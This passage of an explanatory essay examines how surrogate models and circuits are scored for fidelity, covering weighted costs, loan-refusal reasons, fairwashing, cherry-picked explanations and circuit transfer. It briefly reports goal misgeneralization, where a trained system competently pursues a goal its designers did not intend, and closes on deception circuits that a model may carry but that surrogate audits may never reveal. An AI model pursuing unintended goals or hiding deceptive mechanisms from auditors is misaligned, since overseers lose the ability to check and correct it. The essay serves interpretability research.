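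They proved a second kind of guarantee, in which the image stays the same and the components outside the circuit can take any values they would take on slightly altered images. This addresses the worry that a circuit's score depends on the choice of ablation. Circuits chosen with zero or mean ablation met this condition in only 33% to 63% of cases.

The digit network has about 10,000 parameters, while GPT-2 small has more than 100 million. Hadad and colleagues say current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, so nobody can yet check the IOI circuit this way.

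Where proofs are possible, they can make sampling much more informative. Suppose a disagreement between a drone's network and its surrogate causes a loss of 10,000 when another drone is within two cells and at most 10 otherwise. If a verifier proves that the network and surrogate agree whenever another drone is that close, 10,000 samples with no disagreements bound the expected loss at 0.0003 × 10 = 0.003 per decision, compared with 3 without the proof. The proof only has to cover the high-loss states, but someone has to decide which states those are.

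## Who decides what a disagreement costs?

To calculate a weighted score, someone has to state how serious the consequences of each disagreement are. The main objection to consequence-weighted fidelity is that the people affected by a decision often have different views on this, and sometimes nobody knows.

Suppose a bank wants to replace its network with a readable surrogate and has two candidates, one cautious and one lenient. It runs both on 10,000 past applications, and everyone accepts the network's decisions as correct. A surrogate's refusal or approval is therefore wrongful when the network decided the opposite. The lender thinks a wrongful approval costs five times as much as a wrongful refusal, because a default loses the money lent while a refusal loses only the interest. An advocate for the applicants thinks a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful approval, because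 it can leave someone without a home.

| | Cautious surrogate | Lenient surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 160 | 40 |
| Wrongful approvals | 20 | 80 |
| Agreement rate | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Total cost to the lender | 160 + (20 × 5) = 260 | 40 + (80 × 5) = 440 |
| Total cost to the advocate | (160 × 5) + 20 = 820 | (40 × 5) + 80 = 280 |

The lender prefers the cautious surrogate and the advocate prefers the lenient one, and neither is mistaken. The lenient surrogate also has the higher agreement rate, so the lender could fairly object that the rate isn't a neutral measure.

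The two surrogates tie when a wrongful approval is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. The lender and the advocate therefore don't need to agree on the exact ratio, only on whether it is above or below 2. They would both prefer a third surrogate with 30 wrongful refusals and 15 wrongful approvals. How they weigh the two errors only matters when one surrogate makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

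### Reasons for refusing a loan

Similar conflicts arise when an explanation only has to account for a decision. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing those reasons. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses a form of SHAP to divide the difference in their scores among several factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

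Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

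Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but cause another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule.

The law settles part of the dispute by requiring that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. One official example compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, which supports using a reference profile near that mark. But the rules don't require any particular method or specify how to treat joint effects. In 2025 the federal regulator withdrew guidance that applied the duty to give accurate reasons to complex algorithms, although the duty remains.

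### Averaging over plausible costs

Accuracy, like the agreement rate, gives every error the same weight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) notes that accuracy therefore ranks classifiers correctly by the harm their errors do only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

When the costs are uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging over a plausible range. Their example is tamoxifen, a drug that doctors recommend to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold. The thresholds in use run from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models, one of which they had adjusted for a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, the adjusted model had the worst Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. Within the plausible range it had the best, at 0.000545 compared with 0.000662, and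 small changes to the range didn't affect the ranking.

This method could also score surrogates by counting a disagreement only if a plausible threshold lay between the model's output and the surrogate's. For tamoxifen, outputs of 2.5% and 1.8% would count, but 90% and 60% would not.

But people still have to agree on the range. The lender and the advocate could compromise by averaging over every division of the cost between the two errors, from the lender's ratio of 5 to 1 to the advocate's 1 to 5. If they weight each division equally, the average is 1 to 1, which gives the agreement rate again. The lender would have little reason to accept this.

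### What an explanation is worth to a decision-maker

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value explanations by how much they improve decisions. They first specify a decision task: the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility for each combination of action and state. The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the expected utility of an ideal decision-maker.

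In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, while no biopsy scores 0.5 either way. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. With no other information, the best policy is never to do a biopsy, which scores 0.5. Now suppose an X-ray shows that a third of patients have a 70% risk and the rest have a 10% risk. The best policy is then to biopsy only the high-risk group, which scores an average of (1/3 × 0.7) + (2/3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.567, so the X-ray is worth about 0.067.

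Guo and colleagues define three measures of an explanation's value:

- The theoretic value is the ideal decision-maker's score with the inputs, minus their score with no information about the case.
- The human-complementary value is the ideal decision-maker's score with the inputs, minus the score they could get from knowing only what people decided without the explanation.
- The behavioural value is people's average score with the explanation, minus their average score without it.

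The first two measure how much room there is for improvement, so they are the same for every explanation. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do with each explanation alone, or with the explanation and people's earlier decisions.

An ideal decision-maker who has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation method uses only those inputs and that prediction and so can't add information. If they have all the model's inputs, they don't need the prediction either, because they know exactly how the inputs relate to the outcome.

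A perfect surrogate would therefore help this person no more than a useless one. Surrogates can improve decisions only because real people overlook things or reason badly. Scoring surrogates by decisions thus requires specifying who the users are as well as how serious each mistake is, since a surrogate that helps a trainee may not help a specialist.

The proof assumes that the inputs and prediction fully determine the explanation. This holds for a known model, but it's doubtful when the user is trying to find out which model they have. Two models can give the same answer for different internal reasons, and an explanation based on their internal activity could reveal the difference.

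### Two demonstrations and a warning

For their medical demonstration, Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to detect heart problems. The inputs improved the score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score with no information. The study also tested LIME, SHAP and two methods that show the doctor a similar patient. The similar patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations improved the score much less than the inputs did. The explanations also added little to the doctors' decisions. However, Guo and colleagues simulated those decisions by applying fixed rules to radiology reports.

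The utilities in this demonstration are also open to dispute. Failing to biopsy a sick patient lowers utility by 0.5 compared with the right choice, and so does biopsying a healthy one. The two errors therefore count equally, as they do for accuracy. Guo and colleagues chose 0.5 for illustration, but many doctors would reject it.

The interpretability demonstration was an audit of two language models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. The auditor had to decide which training a model had received. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The ideal decision-maker's score rose until the explanation included three features, then levelled off with about 4% of the total possible gain remaining. The auditor's accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with three features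 and 4 points with five, which suggests that it left much of the available information unused. But the auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B, so this result may not apply to people.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Random highlights contain no information about the model, yet they would score almost as highly as the real ones on a measure based only on decisions. Better decisions are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, and fidelity needs a separate measure.

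### The worst case over unknown costs

When the utility is unknown, Guo and colleagues recommend a worst-case analysis over a class of decision problems. They represent every possible utility with a family of simple ones, each with a threshold probability at which the decision-maker switches actions. They calculate the value of the information at each threshold and report the lowest value.

If the class includes every threshold, the lowest value is always zero. In the biopsy example, a doctor who biopsies whenever the risk exceeds 5% would biopsy both groups, and a doctor who requires a 90% risk would biopsy neither, so the X-ray is worth nothing to either doctor. Even a perfect test becomes worthless as the threshold approaches 0, because the doctor loses almost nothing by biopsying everyone. So someone has to exclude the extreme thresholds, which again requires a judgement about how bad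 each kind of error is.

Comparing two explanations at every threshold is more useful. If one explanation is at least as good as the other at every threshold, it is at least as good for every user, so users don't have to agree on costs. Otherwise the method gives no overall ranking, as with the bank's two surrogates, whose ranking reverses when the cost ratio passes 2.

### Weights from the model's own values

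In reinforcement learning, weights can be calculated from action values, which may avoid these disputes because nobody sets the weights by hand. However, if the network itself estimates the values, its mistakes carry over into the weights. Suppose a delivery robot's network has rarely encountered ice. At an icy bridge, it estimates a value of 10 for crossing and 9.9 for going round. In fact the robot would slide into the river, so crossing is worth 0. VIPER's weight for this state is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, although the choice really makes a difference of 9.9. An ordinary junction where the network estimates a difference of 2 gets 20 times the weight of the bridge. A small tree will therefore be fitted to the junction first, and its choice at the bridge will hardly affect its score.

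This is most likely to happen in rare states, where the network has had the least training in estimating values. These are also the states where people most want the weights to emphasize serious mistakes.

Flores and colleagues describe a similar problem with AUC, a common score for how well a classifier ranks cases. They cite the statistician David Hand's argument that AUC lets the model's scores determine how much each of the two kinds of error counts relative to the other. The model was trained to predict outcomes, and its training included no information about how bad it is to miss a cancer.

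A network's values can also reflect the wrong aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system still acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, usually because the two goals led to the same behaviour in training. For example, a robot that always delivered parcels to the same loading bay in training might learn to reach the bay, whether or not it has the parcel. By its values, a detour would then be bad, but dropping the parcel wouldn't matter.

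The network's own value estimates may be the wrong choice, even for someone who wants to know what the network is trying to do. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined a system with separate components for choosing actions and estimating values, and reports that the two had learned different goals. If disagreements were weighted by such a system's value estimates, the weights could reflect neither the designers' aims nor the goals that drive its behaviour.

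Training methods have improved since then, but they haven't eliminated the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), standard training still produced unintended goals in simple grid worlds. Methods that focus training on environments where the system falls furthest short of the best possible result were more robust, but they didn't always find the policy they were designed to find.

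It is safer to take the weights from a simulator that scores each action by the designers' own reward. This corrects the network's mistaken estimates, but if the reward leaves out something people care about, the weights will leave it out too.

### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

The person who supplies a surrogate may also want it to give a particular impression. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) measured how much fairer a readable surrogate could look than the model it was supposed to explain. It defined unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share who receive a given prediction.

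| Data | Agreement rate | Model's gap | Surrogate's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 90.8% | 13 points | 5.8 points |
| Reoffending, by race | 74.8% | 17 points | 8.0 points |

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found the same effect at agreement rates higher than 74.8%, a rate that might have made an auditor suspicious. They tested surrogates that were at most half as unfair as their models. Agreement rates were above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. The rates were similar on new people, and often with other models too. They concluded that relying on fidelity alone can be misleading.

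A stricter agreement threshold wouldn't necessarily help. About a third of the people in the income data are women. Reducing the gap from 13 to 5.8 points requires changing the predictions for only 7.2% of the women, or about 2.4% of everyone. A surrogate could therefore understate the gap by more than half and still agree with the model 97% of the time.

Weighting by the size of each person's loss wouldn't necessarily expose this either, because the problem is the pattern of disagreements across groups. Comparing fidelity between groups may reveal it, but comparing the model's own gap between groups with the surrogate's is a more direct test. Anyone who can calculate the agreement rate already has the model's predictions, so they can run this test if they also know who belongs to each group.

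### Would publishing the weights help?

Published weights would let the lender and the advocate see what they disagree about. But a provider could choose the weights after seeing the results. The bank could say that a wrongful approval is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal if it prefers the cautious surrogate, or 1.5 times as bad if it prefers the lenient one, and both ratios would sound reasonable.

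*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. In one of its examples, a bank's model refuses a woman a loan. It would have accepted her if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man. It would also have accepted her if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older. The first explanation needs fewer changes (two rather than three), but the second has a slightly smaller total distance after rescaling (1.025 rather than 1.044). A lender that would rather not mention gender can compare the two explanations before saying that it chooses them by distance.

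Audits may not catch this. In another example, a provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but was really avoiding any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases fitted the claim, and only 8 of the first 100 contradicted it. At that rate, a random audit of ten cases would find no contradictions 43% of the time. Hinns and colleagues point out that even fully reproducing the stated procedure can't show that the provider didn't try other procedures first. They recommend that high-stakes fields such as banking agree on standards in advance.

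Fixing the weights in advance would prevent a provider from choosing them to suit the result, but it would also reveal which errors carry little weight. If nearly all the weight is on large loans, a surrogate can misrepresent how the model treats small ones and still score almost as well. Publishing the counts of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals alongside any weighted score would let readers apply their own weights and work out that the bank's two surrogates tie at a ratio of 2.

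### The case for the agreement rate

These problems strengthen the case for the agreement rate as a common standard. Measuring it requires the model's predictions but not its internal workings or the real outcomes, as Burger notes of unweighted fidelity in general. It needs no cost model either, so an outside auditor can calculate it without first deciding what a refused loan is worth. A few rare cases also affect it less than they would a heavily weighted score.

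The agreement rate also makes comparisons easier. Two teams that test surrogates of the same model on the same inputs can compare their rates directly, but they can compare weighted scores only if they also used the same weights. Aïvodji and colleagues (2021) acknowledged criticisms of label agreement but used it partly because it was still the popular measure for surrogates of whole models.

A provider also has fewer ways to tune the agreement rate to a desired result, because it has no weights to adjust. But the provider may still control which inputs are tested. A surrogate that disagrees with the model on 100 of 1,000 difficult applications has an agreement rate of 90%. Adding 9,000 easy applications on which they always agree raises the rate to 99% without changing the surrogate. The agreement rate is hard to manipulate only if someone other than the provider chooses the test inputs,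 or if everyone agrees on them in advance.

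## Can a harmless disagreement still be informative?

Another objection to weighting disagreements by harm applies even when everyone agrees on how harmful each disagreement is. A disagreement that does no harm today may show that the surrogate follows a different rule from the model, and the two rules may diverge badly once conditions change. A score that gives such a disagreement almost no weight hides this evidence.

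Suppose a network controls a car's speed and slows down whenever the road is wet. A surrogate slows down whenever the windscreen wipers are on. An engineer compares them on 10,000 moments of city driving. In 99% of these, the wipers are on if the road is wet and off if it is dry. In the other 100, a cleaning truck has just washed the street, so the road is wet but the wipers are off, and only the network slows down. These streets are quiet, so each disagreement has a harm score of only 1. A second surrogate responds to the wetness of the road, as the network does, but gets it wrong at random 2% of the time, and each of these errors also has a harm score of 1.

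The company then sends its cars to a mountain valley where melting snow wets the road on sunny days. There, whether the wipers are on matches whether the road is wet only 60% of the time, and traffic is fast, so each disagreement carries a loss of 100.

| | Wiper surrogate | Road surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate in the city | 99% | 98% |
| Cost per decision in the city | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Agreement rate in the valley | 60% | 98% |
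| Cost per decision in the valley | 40 | 2 |

The wrong surrogate for the valley does better on both the weighted score from the city and the agreement rate. The useful information is in the lists of disagreements. All 100 of the wiper surrogate's disagreements are on newly washed streets, while the road surrogate's 200 have no pattern. An engineer who read a few from each list could probably guess which surrogate used the wrong rule.

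Weighting could have given the right answer if the engineer had known about the valley. Wet roads with the wipers off are 40 times as common there and 100 times as serious, so each washed street would count 4,000 times as much. The objection therefore applies to weights taken from one set of conditions and used in another. People often have no other weights, because they don't know what will change.

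### Surrogates under new conditions

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found this kind of failure in small language models. They trained two-layer models to close brackets correctly, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the part of each model that finds the matching bracket, keeping only the few dimensions in which its internal activity varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the originals were still almost perfect, but the simplified models often made different predictions. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the originals needed for unfamiliar patterns.

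A different simplification, which made the model attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, erred in the other direction. It matched the original model everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original model handles deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues also trained models to complete Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages than on Java. Agreement fell most when they simplified a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the code. On repeated words, it dropped to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. Here the disagreements on familiar data helped identify the head whose simplification would cause the most disagreement on other languages. This kind of warning was much weaker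 for the bracket models, because there were hardly any disagreements on familiar patterns.

These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues used only training data to fit the simplifications that lost accuracy. They suggest that including data from the new conditions might close some of the gap. Not every change caused a problem, since deeper nesting in Java had no discernible effect on agreement.

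A disagreement can even go from harmful to helpful. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices on data from the middle 80% of incomes, fitted a linear surrogate to it, and tested both models on that range and on the highest and lowest tenths. The errors below are root mean squared errors against actual prices.

| Incomes | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
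|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle and at the top. But replacing the network with the surrogate would make predictions worse in the middle and better at the top. An effect on predictions measured in the middle would therefore be wrong for the top, and the difference can't be detected from the fidelity score.

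In Eshbaugh's insurance experiment, described earlier, the 8% of variation that the surrogate missed included the network's whole advantage over a linear model fitted directly to the data. That mismatch was not harmless, and a score weighted by errors in predicted costs would have exposed it, so the result is better evidence against unweighted fidelity scores than against weighted ones.

### Comparing reasons as well as outputs

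If the wipers and the road had matched in every city test, the engineer would have had no disagreements to examine, and could have found the different rule only by comparing how the network and the surrogate use their inputs. Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, proposed a measure for this comparison called ShapGAP. It calculates SHAP contributions for both the model and the surrogate on the same inputs, then measures how far apart they are. Two models can agree perfectly in their outputs and still have a large ShapGAP if they use their inputs differently.

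The result depends on how SHAP handles features that tend to occur together. To find a feature's contribution, SHAP has to fill in the features it has not yet added. One version fills them in at random from the whole data set. Another uses only cases that match the features already added. Suppose the road is wet in 50% of the city moments and the wipers are on in 49%. On a rainy day, both the network and the wiper surrogate output 1, meaning "slow down". Their SHAP contributions are:

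| How SHAP fills in missing features | Network: road | Network: wipers | Surrogate: road | Surrogate: wipers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all cases | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| From matching cases | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.02 |

The last column is the straight-line distance between the two pairs of contributions. The first version clearly shows that the rules differ even though their outputs agree, while the second barely shows it. If the wipers are on, the road must be wet, so the second version gives the wipers half the credit for the network's decision although the network ignores them. The first version works because it includes combinations that seldom occur in the city, such as a wet road with the wipers off. These unrealistic inputs separate the two rules here, although they can distort a local explanation of a loan decision.

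A catalogue of explanation measures from DFKI, a German AI research centre, also includes two other ways to compare reasons: the overlap between the features that each model ranks highest, and the similarity of the smallest changes that would alter each model's decision. All of these comparisons need many extra queries to the original model. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) points out that SHAP needs thousands of runs per case. That is impractical on a slow simulator, and the slowness is usually why people wanted a surrogate.

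### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers often study language models with public internals and hope that the findings apply to closed commercial models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested when that hope is justified. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on four benchmarks of reading and reasoning questions with fixed answer choices.

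They distinguish four levels of fidelity. Prediction fidelity compares how strongly two models favour one answer over another. Attribution fidelity compares how much that preference changes when a sentence is deleted from the prompt. Mechanistic fidelity compares internal activity, such as which sentences the models attend to. Cross-level fidelity measures how well the open model's internal activity predicts the other model's attributions. The scores below are median values of r², the squared correlation, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

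| Level | What is compared | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Preference for "yes" over "no" | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Effect of deleting each sentence | 0.451 |
| Mechanistic | Attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Mechanistic | Size of the internal response to a deletion | 0.843 |
| Mechanistic | Alignment of that response with the answer | 0.201 |
| Cross-level | One model's attention and another's attributions | 0.002 |

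Models that attend to the same sentences can evidently differ in which sentences affect their answers. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither prediction fidelity nor mechanistic fidelity implies attribution fidelity. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168, while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.719. Random variation is not the main reason for the low sentence-level score, because repeated measurements agreed with an r² of at least 0.913.

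However, the results don't show that models generally agree more about answers than about reasons, because much of the prediction score comes from sorting questions into the same two groups, "yes" and "no". Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity among questions whose correct answer is "yes" (0.498 compared with 0.428), but slightly lower among "no" questions (0.407 compared with 0.429). When both models were right, attribution fidelity was more than twice as high as prediction fidelity. But restricting the comparison to correct answers narrows the range of preferences, which tends to lower the prediction score, so this reversal may overstate how well the models agree about reasons.

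Averages also hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence in a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. It was right 82% of the time on the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, but only 47% of the time on the rest. Picking a sentence by word overlap was right 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its guesses were reliable.

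Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, had more success by discarding disagreements. They used cheap language models to produce LIME and SHAP explanations for expensive ones. They first tested each cheap model on a sample of up to 50 inputs and accepted it only if its explanations were at least 90% as faithful to the expensive model as the expensive model's own. They then used its explanation for an input only if the two models gave the same answer. The cheap models' explanations reached over 90% fidelity at about 11% of the cost, although the test partly guarantees that fidelity by excluding cheap models that fall short.

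This method treats every disagreement as a warning, even a harmless one. But agreement on an input doesn't show that the reasons match. The wiper surrogate would pass the second check on every rainy day, so the first check, which tests the explanations themselves, is essential.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Circuits are supposed to describe a model's mechanism, so they should show when the model has switched to a different rule. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, written in several sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections, though circuits within each group shared many. Circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. Since people can word a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues argue that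 it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. In one case, they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but it favoured singular verbs.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this more directly by running each circuit on prompts of a different kind. It covers four tasks and three models, with variants that change the wording, complexity or subject matter. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. One task lists objects and boxes, then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

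A circuit can be highly faithful without being a single mechanism. A circuit found on a mixture of arithmetic and box questions had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the mixed circuit had evidently combined parts of two mechanisms.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits can differ without the mechanism changing. It describes 75 circuits for copying a word from an earlier sequence, found by testing five models on words of different frequencies. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but adding the connections found for only one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as it did on that range. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in circuits for at least three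 of the five sets of prompts recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance.

Much of the difference came from the search itself. In the largest model, three searches on prompts with words of the same frequency found circuits that shared only 21% to 27% of their connections. These circuits still worked about equally well on each other's prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this non-uniqueness, meaning that two different circuits perform nearly as well as the full model.

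A control experiment showed that the method could detect a real difference. Small models learned to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Switching off components in six models confirmed that the two rules used separate parts. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Did the circuits transfer? |
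|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.37 to 0.76 | Largely |
| Copying or recalling | 0.21 | No |
| Variant of a task | Median 0.45 to 0.55 | Both ways in 43 of 136 pairs |
| Sentence template | Near zero between the two groups | One reported failure |

Overlap here is the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit. The studies used different methods and circuit sizes, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even within one study, overlap can be a poor guide to whether circuits transfer both ways. Among the 136 pairs of variants, the median overlap was 0.54 when circuits transferred both ways and 0.55 when they transferred only one way.

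The findings are compatible, because changing how common the words are does not necessarily change how a model solves a task, but changing the sentence structure may. Transfer is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap, so the seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest sign of different mechanisms within a task. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. Wu and colleagues' evidence is mostly about overlap, although near-zero overlap is much more striking than the differences between word frequencies.

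Faithfulness scores can't establish whether a disagreement matters. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared known circuits with altered versions of the same size. Some altered circuits got higher faithfulness scores than the known circuits, despite reproducing substantially less of the model's behaviour on new prompts. On the IOI task, the rate of such errors was 33.9% with mean ablation and 3.9% with zero ablation.

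### Which differences are worth investigating?

One reply to the objection is that nobody can investigate every difference, and many lead nowhere. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports some connections for only one range of word frequencies, and around 90% of these turned up in just one of three searches. Someone who tried to explain all these connections would mostly be studying noise. On this view, the harm a disagreement does should decide whether it counts in the score, and the unweighted list should only be used to suggest what to investigate.

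That is a reasonable division of labour, and it needs less work than the reply implies. If a pattern accounts for a tenth of all disagreements, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, however many disagreements there are in total. This requires every disagreement to have the same chance of being drawn, whatever its cost. Suppose the city test also found five serious disagreements that cost 1,000 each. If the engineer drew disagreements in proportion to cost, only 2% of the draws would involve washed streets, and 30 draws would have a 45% chance of including one. The engineer would do better to read all five serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

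Repeating the fit helps separate patterns from noise. If a surrogate fitted to fresh data disagrees with the model on the same kind of input, the difference is probably in the rule. The engineer can then test that rule, even if she has never heard of the valley, by running the network and the surrogate on wet roads with the wipers off at several speeds. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* takes a similar approach with circuits. It groups prompts that seem to use similar components, treats each group as a hypothesis, and tests whether the groups' circuits behave differently.

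The agreement rate alone does little to show what to investigate, since 99% agreement over 10,000 cases could mean 100 disagreements with the same cause or 100 unrelated errors. Even a full list of disagreements cannot reveal a difference between the model and its explanation that never appears in testing. This matters most to someone who wants to rule out a hidden mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers researchers who search a surrogate for circuits that produce deception and find none. They can conclude only that they did not find such circuits in the surrogate. The model may still have them, and ordinary tests may never trigger them.
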